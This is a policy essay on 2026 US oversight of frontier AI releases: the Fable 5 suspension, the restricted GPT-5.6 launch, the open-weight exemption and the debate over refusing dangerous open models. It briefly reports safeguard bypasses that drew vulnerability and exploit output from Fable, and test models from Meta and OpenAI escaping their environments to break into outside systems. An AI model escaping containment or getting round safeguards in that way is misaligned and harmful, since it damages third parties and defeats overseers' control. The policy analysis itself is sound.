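In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company withheld it from the public. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that by May the Trump administration, which had promised to free AI from government constraints, was preparing to become a gatekeeper. An early draft of the resulting order gave the government 90 days with each new model. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that President Trump shelved that draft because he thought it would stifle innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had left his post as White House AI czar in March, dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days.

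On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs officials to design a classified test of models' hacking abilities and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. The order states that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing a model.

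On paper, a model's release doesn't depend on what the review finds. The order sets no standard that a model must meet. It also leaves open what happens if the testers and the developer still disagree on day 30, and the Brennan Center infers that the developer could release the model anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise concludes that the order stops short of licensing, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part. The test also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify for review.

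The disclaimer limits only how officials may read one section of the order. It doesn't reduce their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### How the government took Fable offline

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of the same model: Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was for general use, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. On June 12 the company received an export-control directive to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive gave no details of the security concern.

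The concern turned out to be a report by Amazon researchers, who had found prompts that got past Fable's safeguards and led it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. By the reviewer's formula, the marginal risk was close to zero. This is Anthropic's own account of a dispute in which it had a lot of money at stake, though the company adds that government testers at CAISI agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

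Officials may have been worried about Fable's ability more broadly, with the bypass only prompting the order. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said that the administration had already tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, and that the model had to stay locked down until the government's own security systems were stronger.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had promised to give officials early access to future models and their safeguards. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* describes the Commerce Department as dropping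 a licence requirement in return for security commitments. So for 18 days two American models literally required a licence, at least for foreign users.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

Before Fable was back, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before launch. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

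The model went to about 20 companies on June 26. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI agreed to the request, but wrote in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer systems. On July 8, officials approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

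### Why critics call it licensing

The administration says companies take part by choice. A White House official told Axios that the "voluntary framework" was complete by its deadline and that officials were discussing next steps with many companies (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). A person familiar with the GPT-5.6 request told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had abilities like those of Mythos, not because officials had suddenly become stricter. OpenAI had also begun showing the model to officials before Anthropic's went offline, so fear of the same treatment can't fully explain its cooperation.

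Critics on the left and the right argue that the government is now licensing models in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concedes that no single step created a licensing regime but argues that the steps together amount to one, because every developer now knows what happened to the company that refused a request. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute used almost the same words to Semafor. PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, complained of an "almost vibes-based system" for deciding which models get approval.

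Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have created a permit system without a statute, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt to run one. The export-control directive, however, had much of the effect of a permit system.

The critics are right about GPT-5.6. Its developer would have preferred to launch on June 26 but waited 12 days for the government's agreement, having just seen a competitor lose its best product. It is harder to judge whether the label fits every release since then, because nobody outside the process knows what officials ask for or whether they have ever refused.

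The framework also isn't pre-release approval in the full sense, because it has no published standard for a model to meet. Premise 4 of the critics' argument is that the standard demands assurance against serious harm, and an open-weight developer would have to guess this framework's standard from how officials behaved in June. They acted on one narrow bypass, in a model whose safeguards testers had attacked for thousands of hours. Anthropic warned in a statement that applying the same standard to the whole industry would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. An open model could not meet that standard, because its users can remove all of its safeguards.

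### What people report about the exemption

Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies attended the August 4 meeting at the White House. Officials did not let them scan or photograph the framework, so public accounts of it are based largely on memory.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers a model only if it is closed, is among the most capable of its time and could endanger national security, but it doesn't clearly define the last two conditions. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. The framework also states that it should not be read as restricting open models once developers have released them.

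Other reports agree that open models are outside the framework, including *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). Hess describes the exemption as one for American companies' models. These reports don't settle how far the exemption goes. The words "once released" would protect weights that are already public, but they leave open what happens before release, when a pre-release review would take place.

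If Axios has the definition right, an open model isn't covered at any stage, and the disclaimer about released models only adds reassurance. But before launch, a model is neither open nor closed. Many developers also sell access first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, which it announced 11 days before releasing the weights. If an American company did this with a state-of-the-art model, the hosted version might be covered, and the disclaimer would not help because the company would not yet have released the weights. It is unclear from reporting so far whether a company can avoid review by declaring that it intends to publish the weights.

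The exemption may also be temporary. Officials told companies at the meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which draws on American press reports, adds that exempt models might need review later if their abilities increased sharply. An extension would require a different kind of test, because the reported terms deal with a model as its developer would launch it, while reviewers of an open model would have to fine-tune it as an attacker would.

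Some makers of open models have not welcomed the exemption. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that some are unsure whether they may submit a model, and that some fear customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". The exemption could therefore cost them sales without stopping any release. Nolan also notes that companies trying to catch up with the leaders may instead benefit from facing fewer obstacles.

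### Why the June method would fail on published weights

Everything the government achieved in June depended on Anthropic running the model itself. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on June 9 and people had downloaded them at the same rate as gpt-oss-120b, there would have been about 300,000 downloads in the three days before the directive arrived. The real figure might have been far lower, since Fable is probably much harder to run, but a few copies in the wrong hands would have been enough to defeat the directive's purpose. Anthropic could have taken down its own download page, but it could not have recalled the copies.

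The remedy would also have failed, because users could have run their copies without the new classifier. Even the GPT-5.6 approach would have only partly worked. A developer can give weights to 20 companies under contract before publishing them, although one leak would end the trial. After publishing the weights, the developer could not narrow access to them, as OpenAI still could have done with GPT-5.6 after its broad launch.

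This makes the exemption odd, given the government's stated worry about hacking. Officials can review a closed model late, as they did with Fable, but a review is useful only before release for open models, which the framework exempts. MacCarthy, who wants mandatory reviews, objects to the exemption.

One argument for the exemption is that a voluntary American review was unlikely to reach the strongest open models, which are Chinese. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios for *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. In the same article, Kyle Chan of Brookings says the administration seems to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition. An unpublished review with no fixed standard might well have kept American open models near the frontier from being released, given how little it took to bring down Fable.

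### The options for Chinese models

The administration has considered other ways of dealing with Chinese open models. Axios lists an executive order, discussed in 2025, that would have let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. The Commerce Department weighed supply-chain rules and the Entity List, a register of foreign firms that Americans may not supply with controlled goods without a licence. The NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director considered an advisory discouraging use of the models.

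These measures apply to the people who use, host or do business with a model, so they would affect copies already in circulation to different degrees. None of them involves reviewing a model before release.

| Option | Whom it would bind | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Companies dealing with the listed developer | Little or none |
| Conditions on hosting | American companies that run the model for customers | Covers hosted copies, but not private ones |
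| Official advisory | Nobody | Only as far as users take the advice |
| Ban on government purchases | Public agencies and their suppliers | Covers official use only |

The hosting rule comes closest to the June action, because a host controls the servers and can add filters, monitor accounts or shut the model down. The word "guaranteed" is its weak point. If Anthropic is right that no provider can make a model fully resistant to attack, no host could honestly give that guarantee, and the rule would be a de facto ban on hosting. A rule based on liability alone would let companies decide whether hosting was worth the risk. Neither version would affect someone who ran a stripped copy of Kimi K3 on rented machines abroad.

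The Entity List came closest to being used. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Kimi K3's release the next month revived efforts inside the administration to impose what the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, citing Axios, called "de facto bans" on foreign open models (Zhang, 2026, *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*).

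### What has changed since August

By mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese open-model developer on the list for copying American models' outputs. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mixture of procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences by companies. In November the administration issued rules restricting remote access to advanced American chips (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*, 2026). Those rules may slow the training of future Chinese models, but they don't affect models already released.

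The framework has barely become clearer. In September companies still did not know who would review their models or exactly which models the framework covered, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026). A coalition from left and right was asking the White House to publish the text, and open-source developers had largely missed the preview, according to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026). Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has requested a copy under freedom-of-information law. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

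Pressure may now come from Congress. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects hearings and subpoenas on AI. Representative Trahan, who cosponsored the FRONTIER Act, wants to move oversight from the national security agencies to a civilian one. The Center for American Progress had already urged the next Congress to investigate the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes if this one would not. It wants a law that lets a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override, with the same limits on restricting open-weight models. That would give publishers of weights a way to challenge an order against them, but it would not settle whether they should need approval before release. Any new law would probably need President Trump's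 signature.

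## The 2026 dispute over mandatory testing and refusing dangerous open models

The August exemption for open models followed several weeks of public argument about whether Washington should restrict them. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 started the argument. The Trump administration was considering sanctions on Chinese labs that it accused of copying American models, and on July 24 a large group of companies published a letter defending open weights. Almost everyone who then joined the debate rejected a ban. They disagreed about mandatory testing, and few discussed what should happen to a powerful open model that does badly in a test.

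### The letter, Amodei's reply and his critics

Willison (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026) counts 235 companies behind the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). He credits Microsoft with organising it, while Techdirt (2026) credits Nvidia. OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, which left Anthropic as the most prominent company that had not signed.

The signatories argue that open weights let startups and public institutions build on strong models without paying frontier prices, and let customers keep control of their data. They concede "real and distinct risks" but think prohibition is the wrong response. They argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, and that outsiders can find flaws in a model they can inspect. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" and want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated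 harms".

The letter does not oppose testing, and the word "premature" leaves room for restrictions later. But restricting models only after demonstrated harm suits closed models better than open ones, which nobody can recall after an attack.

Three days later, Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's absence in a post on the company's website. He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main worry about powerful AI is that an authoritarian government will build stronger models than the United States, and he thinks it hardly matters whether those models are open. He also worries that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open models may carry more of this risk because developers can neither monitor nor withdraw them. Amodei argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate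 American businesses.

He proposes three measures instead: tighter limits on selling chips to China, a crackdown on "industrial-scale" distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. He writes that whether open models pose a greater risk "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance".

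Mike Masnick replied in Techdirt, the technology blog he edits. In his paraphrase, Amodei opposes a ban on open models but would ban "all the conditions that make quality open weight models possible". Masnick asks why distillation is on the list. He argues that a test would catch a dangerous ability however the model acquired it, so a crackdown on distillation would only hurt cheaper competitors.

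Masnick is right that the crackdown would add little protection against misuse if every capable model went through testing. But Amodei proposes it mainly to address his worry about Chinese state power, which Masnick largely dismisses. Amodei's own account also supports part of the complaint. He writes that distillation lets Chinese labs build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow, and those labs publish most of the strongest open models, so stopping it would make future open models weaker. This would still fall short of a ban. The crackdown need not affect a lab that distils from its own models or from other open ones, as Thinking Machines did, unless officials define the offence broadly. Advocates of open models fear that they will, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

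Masnick also objects that mandatory testing tends to become an expensive routine that only the largest companies can afford. David Sacks, who now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, makes a similar argument. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that in July he warned against "bureaucratic controls fueled by hysteria, fear, and companies seeking regulatory capture". In August he predicted that an industry body would start with voluntary standards and end with compulsory ones. Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) quotes him comparing the body to FINRA, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

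Recent events partly support Sacks. The June executive order disclaimed licensing, yet within weeks OpenAI was waiting for officials to approve a launch. State law, however, has moved away from release bans. California replaced the ban in SB 1047 with disclosure rules, and New York dropped a similar ban from the RAISE Act.

Wilson's *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (2024) argues that testing costs too little compared with training to slow anyone down, and that training costs are what concentrate the market. But the burden of testing depends on the size of the company. A $5 million test attack would add a quarter to Arcee's training costs, but only about 3 percent to a $150 million run. If Amodei's exemption depends on capability, it would help Arcee only while its models stayed weak. An efficient small lab would lose the exemption once it caught up, and would then pay proportionally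 far more than Anthropic does. *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), a commentary by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls a capability threshold the right structure but says AI companies alone should not set its level.

### What could happen to an open model that fails

Amodei does not explain in the main text of his post what should happen after a bad test result. A Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supported does not settle the question either. Axios describes it as requiring independent tests every six months, public reports and penalties for companies that don't comply, but mentions no power to stop a release.

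The developer of a closed model can add safeguards and try again, as Anthropic did with Fable, but that doesn't work for published weights.

MacCarthy describes a case that a reviewer might soon have faced. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on August 5 and planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If a mandatory review had found that version 1.2 could break into company networks by itself, Meta would have had four options besides giving up on the release.

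| Remedy | What the public could download | Against biological attack | Against hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | The same weights, later | Little use, because defences take years | Some use, if people fix flaws in the meantime |
| Staged access | Nothing, while vetted users get the model | Works until someone leaks it | Works until someone leaks it |
| Removing the ability | A model that lacks it | Works in small models, unproven in large ones | No known method that spares programming |
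| A smaller model | Weaker weights | Works if the smaller model passes | Works if the smaller model passes |

Delay helps only if defenders use the time. Companies could spend six months using closed models to find and repair flaws in their software before an open model of the same strength appeared. Biological threats are harder to defend against. Anthropic's chief executive fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even if all went well. A delay long enough to matter there would outlast most models' useful life. A competitor's release during the delay could also lower a model's assessed marginal risk, as happened with gpt-oss.

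*Beyond the Binary*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, describes staged access in the most detail. Under its scheme, most models would remain open to everyone. Developers could still let credentialed researchers download frontier models above a safety threshold, as UK Biobank shares medical data with approved scientists. Other researchers could use the models in a sandbox without receiving the weights.

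If approved researchers can download a model's weights, the weights can leak. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted a copy online.

Under the invented figures from the reviewer's formula, a reviewer could allow only a few recipients. The strong model added 0.1 percentage points of yearly risk as a closed service and 0.8 as an open release, and the tolerance was 0.2. If vetted access is as safe as the closed service until a leak and as dangerous as open release afterwards, the expected added risk is 0.1 + 0.7p, where p is the chance that a leak has happened. That stays under 0.2 only while p is below about 14 percent. If each laboratory has a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights each year, 15 laboratories are acceptable in the first year and 20 are not. By the end of the second year, even ten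 are too many. Staged access can therefore support some research for a while, but it doesn't lead to a public release unless something else changes. A sandbox has no such limit, since nobody outside the company holds the weights, but it is a closed service with generous terms.

Removing the hacking ability would not have helped Meta. For biology, filtering or modular training might help, but a developer has to plan either one before training starts.

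Releasing a smaller model is the only remedy that already works for both dangers. OpenAI did something close to this in 2025, when it published gpt-oss and kept stronger models available only through its own service. The developer would still have to test the smaller model, particularly if it was trained on the larger one's outputs. This remedy would not help users who need the stronger model.

Of the four options, only a temporary delay would eventually give the public a model that failed the tests. Amodei can accurately deny that he wants to ban open models as a category, since many of them would pass his tests. But if failing a test has any consequence, his proposal would in practice mean refusing the release of a model that is dangerously good at hacking.

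### The case for refusing

Astral Codex Ten says nobody has admitted to leading the side opposed to open weights. MacCarthy comes closest. He calls banning open models in general "a terrible idea", but he wants to ban any model, open or closed, that fails its assessment. He cites Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who asked a Chinese open model, its guardrails already removed, how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic. The model answered, but MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer was right, which a reviewer would have to establish before calling the model dangerous.

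*Check Before Launch*, a paper from the centrist think tank Third Way, also proposes a mandatory review to determine whether a frontier model is safe to release. Third Way compares this with how the United States regulates other products that affect health and safety before they go on sale.

Much of the case for refusal is that a reviewer who wrongly refuses an open model can approve it six months later, after better tests, but can't undo a wrong approval once the weights are published. If a government is ever going to stop the release of an AI model, waiting for evidence of harm makes least sense when the weights would be public.

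Voluntary restraint also achieves little when competitors don't share it. *Beyond the Binary* gives the example of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic flagged in 2025 as potentially high-risk for helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's open R1, updated that May, scored higher on general benchmarks, and anyone could download it with minimal constraints. General benchmarks are a poor guide to weapons risk, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was dangerous, but it does show why one company's caution may protect nobody. The think tank says that if some models eventually fit no safe tier of openness, that would be a natural consequence of a robust policy and may be the safest course, even though most of the world would have no access to them.

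This argument also has a weakness. People would blame a reviewer for an attack that used an approved model, but hardly anyone would notice the research that a refused model might have made possible. Reviewers would therefore have good reason to refuse borderline models and keep refusing them. To get wrongful refusals corrected, a law would need to require a fresh review after a fixed period.

### Whether anyone could enforce a refusal

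A refusal works best against an American developer that hasn't yet released its model. The company has staff, property and a reputation to lose, and the weights are still on its own computers, where the main remaining danger is theft.

It is much harder to act on a model that a foreign lab has already published. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) also raises the question of whether a government could implement a ban at all.

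MacCarthy answers with a comparison to gun control. He says many countries have banned guns and become safer, despite the objection that only outlaws would then have them. Governments also prohibit child sexual abuse images and pirated films, even though some people still obtain them. He argues that most people get open weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on machines rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. A ban would push the models underground, where ordinary users would not look for them.

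Banning an open model would be more like banning pirated films than banning guns, because files can be copied for free. The law has made film piracy less convenient, but the films are still not hard to find. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A repository can recognise a banned file by its digital fingerprint, but even brief fine-tuning changes the file, so someone would have to check unfamiliar uploads for resemblance to banned models. China's ModelScope would also remain open to anyone outside the United States.

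His point about rented machines is better. A user would need about twenty Nvidia H200 chips to hold K3 in memory at that size, which most criminals don't own. A cloud company could refuse to offer the model and close accounts that it catches running it. But it would not normally know what a customer was running, and checking would mean inspecting private work. This control is also less effective against smaller dangerous models, because people can run small models on their own computers.

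Enforcement through hosts would therefore make an attack harder without preventing it. In the formula, it uses up part of the attacker's budget B. That might stop an unskilled person who depends on a convenient website, but it would hardly affect a government or a competent criminal group.

MacCarthy accepts that the real gap is offshore, where American law has little reach, and proposes cooperating with China to address it. His *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) argues that Washington should treat the risk from Chinese models like the risk from any other, through mandatory safety tests. If access to the American market depended on passing, Chinese labs would have a commercial reason to submit their models, and the United States would have something to offer in talks. He wanted the government to raise this in the AI safety talks the two countries planned to begin in September.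 Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back* proposes a version in which a neutral body writes the standards and authorised auditors certify models against them.

Amodei also thinks testing must be global to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible because China has the same interest in preventing them. Access to the American market is a weaker incentive for open models than for hosted services, since a lab earns little from American downloads of free weights. It could still matter to companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which also sell access through their own servers.

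### What refusals would cost

The most common objection to refusing American open models is that users would turn to Chinese ones. The foreign policy writer Michael Schiffer makes this argument in Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. Most governments, universities and startups can't afford to train a frontier model and will build on someone else's open weights. If American companies stop publishing theirs, he argues, China will keep making progress and the world's software will depend on Chinese models. According to Benzinga's *David Sacks Says Restricting Open Models Won’t Stop China* (2026), Sacks argues that restrictions would not stop China from building "the next Kimi".

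Schiffer's objection applies to few releases if reviewers judge new models against a baseline that includes Chinese models. It is strongest under a fixed limit, which could make American companies withhold models no more dangerous than K3. Those companies would then lose market position for very little gain in safety.

In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, Zvi Mowshowitz partly defends Washington against the complaint that it restricts its frontier models more than Beijing does. He points out that American models are further ahead, and that China restricts its models more than the United States did when American models were at the same level. He believes that an American company with a model at the Chinese level can do more or less what it wants. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren 2026) reported in July that Beijing may restrict exports of open weights, which could also reduce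 foreign supply.

Enforcement would mostly hurt legitimate users. Law firms and security companies run open models because some of their data cannot leave their premises, or because a court or regulator will want to see exactly how they reached a result, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya explains from its own practice. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". The legal software company Harvey built its Tenet model on K3, which would probably fail a fixed limit on hacking ability. If American hosts had been required to remove K3, Harvey would have had to build on a weaker model.

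Amodei's argument against banning business use of Chinese models also counts against MacCarthy's plan, because rules for American hosts mostly affect people who were never going to attack anyone. Refusing a release, by contrast, keeps the weights from attackers and businesses alike, so the case for stopping an unpublished model is considerably stronger than the case for restricting a published one. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* adds that bans invite retaliation, and compares them to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices at home.

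The best evidence that defenders need open models comes from the July breach at Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking ability with their refusals reduced. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mishcon de Reya notes that OpenAI took around ten days to identify the problem. According to The Next Web, American closed tools refused to analyse the attacker's code when Hugging Face investigated, and the company used the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 actions.

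A careful refusal policy might still have allowed the release of GLM-5.2. The model completed only 11 of the 32 steps in the British and American test of network attacks, so it could perhaps have passed a review for hacking. It would be more likely to fail on biology, but a developer might one day be able to remove that knowledge without affecting the model's use in forensic work. A model good enough at hacking to fail the review is a harder case. Closed companies could serve defenders by giving vetted professionals a version without the usual refusals, such as Anthropic's Mythos 5, but in June a government order cut off that model's users without notice. Mishcon de Reya wants tiered access with real accountability, and objects to services whose owners can downgrade them at any time.

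The signatories also expect broad access to help defenders more than attackers, as it did with open-source software, while Amodei thinks the reverse is at least as likely. Each may be right about a different threat. A company can use the same model as attackers to find flaws in its software, and can often fix a flaw within days of a report, but no one can patch a virus that way. An approval rule could reasonably be stricter about biology than about hacking, and developers also have a better chance of removing a model's dangerous abilities in biology.

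Masnick and Sacks worry most about concentration, and Wilson's reply on testing costs answers only part of that objection. Even if testing were free, a rule that open models above some level must fail would reserve everything above that level for companies that sell access to closed models. Anthropic and OpenAI would have the most capable tier to themselves by law, whatever their motives for supporting the rule. The signatories add that a few closed systems would become single points of failure. Supporters of refusal have to argue that its benefits outweigh these harms. They can limit the harms by setting the threshold high and by reviewing closed models just as seriously, since the July breach showed that closed developers also lose control of their models. Third Way's conditions for any review include protecting competition.

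Secrecy makes these drawbacks harder to judge. Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the American framework was still unpublished in October. With no published standard, a developer can't tell whether officials refused its model because of a test result or because a competitor had better connections. According to a separate essay in Just Security, a ban on Chinese models without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a weapons test would help weapon makers and developers who want to train for the test. That justifies hiding the questions, but not the passing score, the attacker's assumed budget or the reasons for a decision.

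In the United States, free-speech law may require some of this openness anyway. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let the mathematician Daniel Bernstein publish an encryption program and the paper describing it, and a district court held that both were speech. An essay in Lawfare recounts the case but argues that publishing model weights is generally not protected in the same way. Another Lawfare contributor argues that language models have a clear claim to protection as pure speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and would build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme regardless. In a 1965 case on Maryland's film censors, the Supreme Court required a prompt decision by a court and put the burden of proof on the censor. Both protections would suit a review of open models. Other rulings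 may restrict the government further, and Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, concludes that they leave it only a narrow path to regulating open models.
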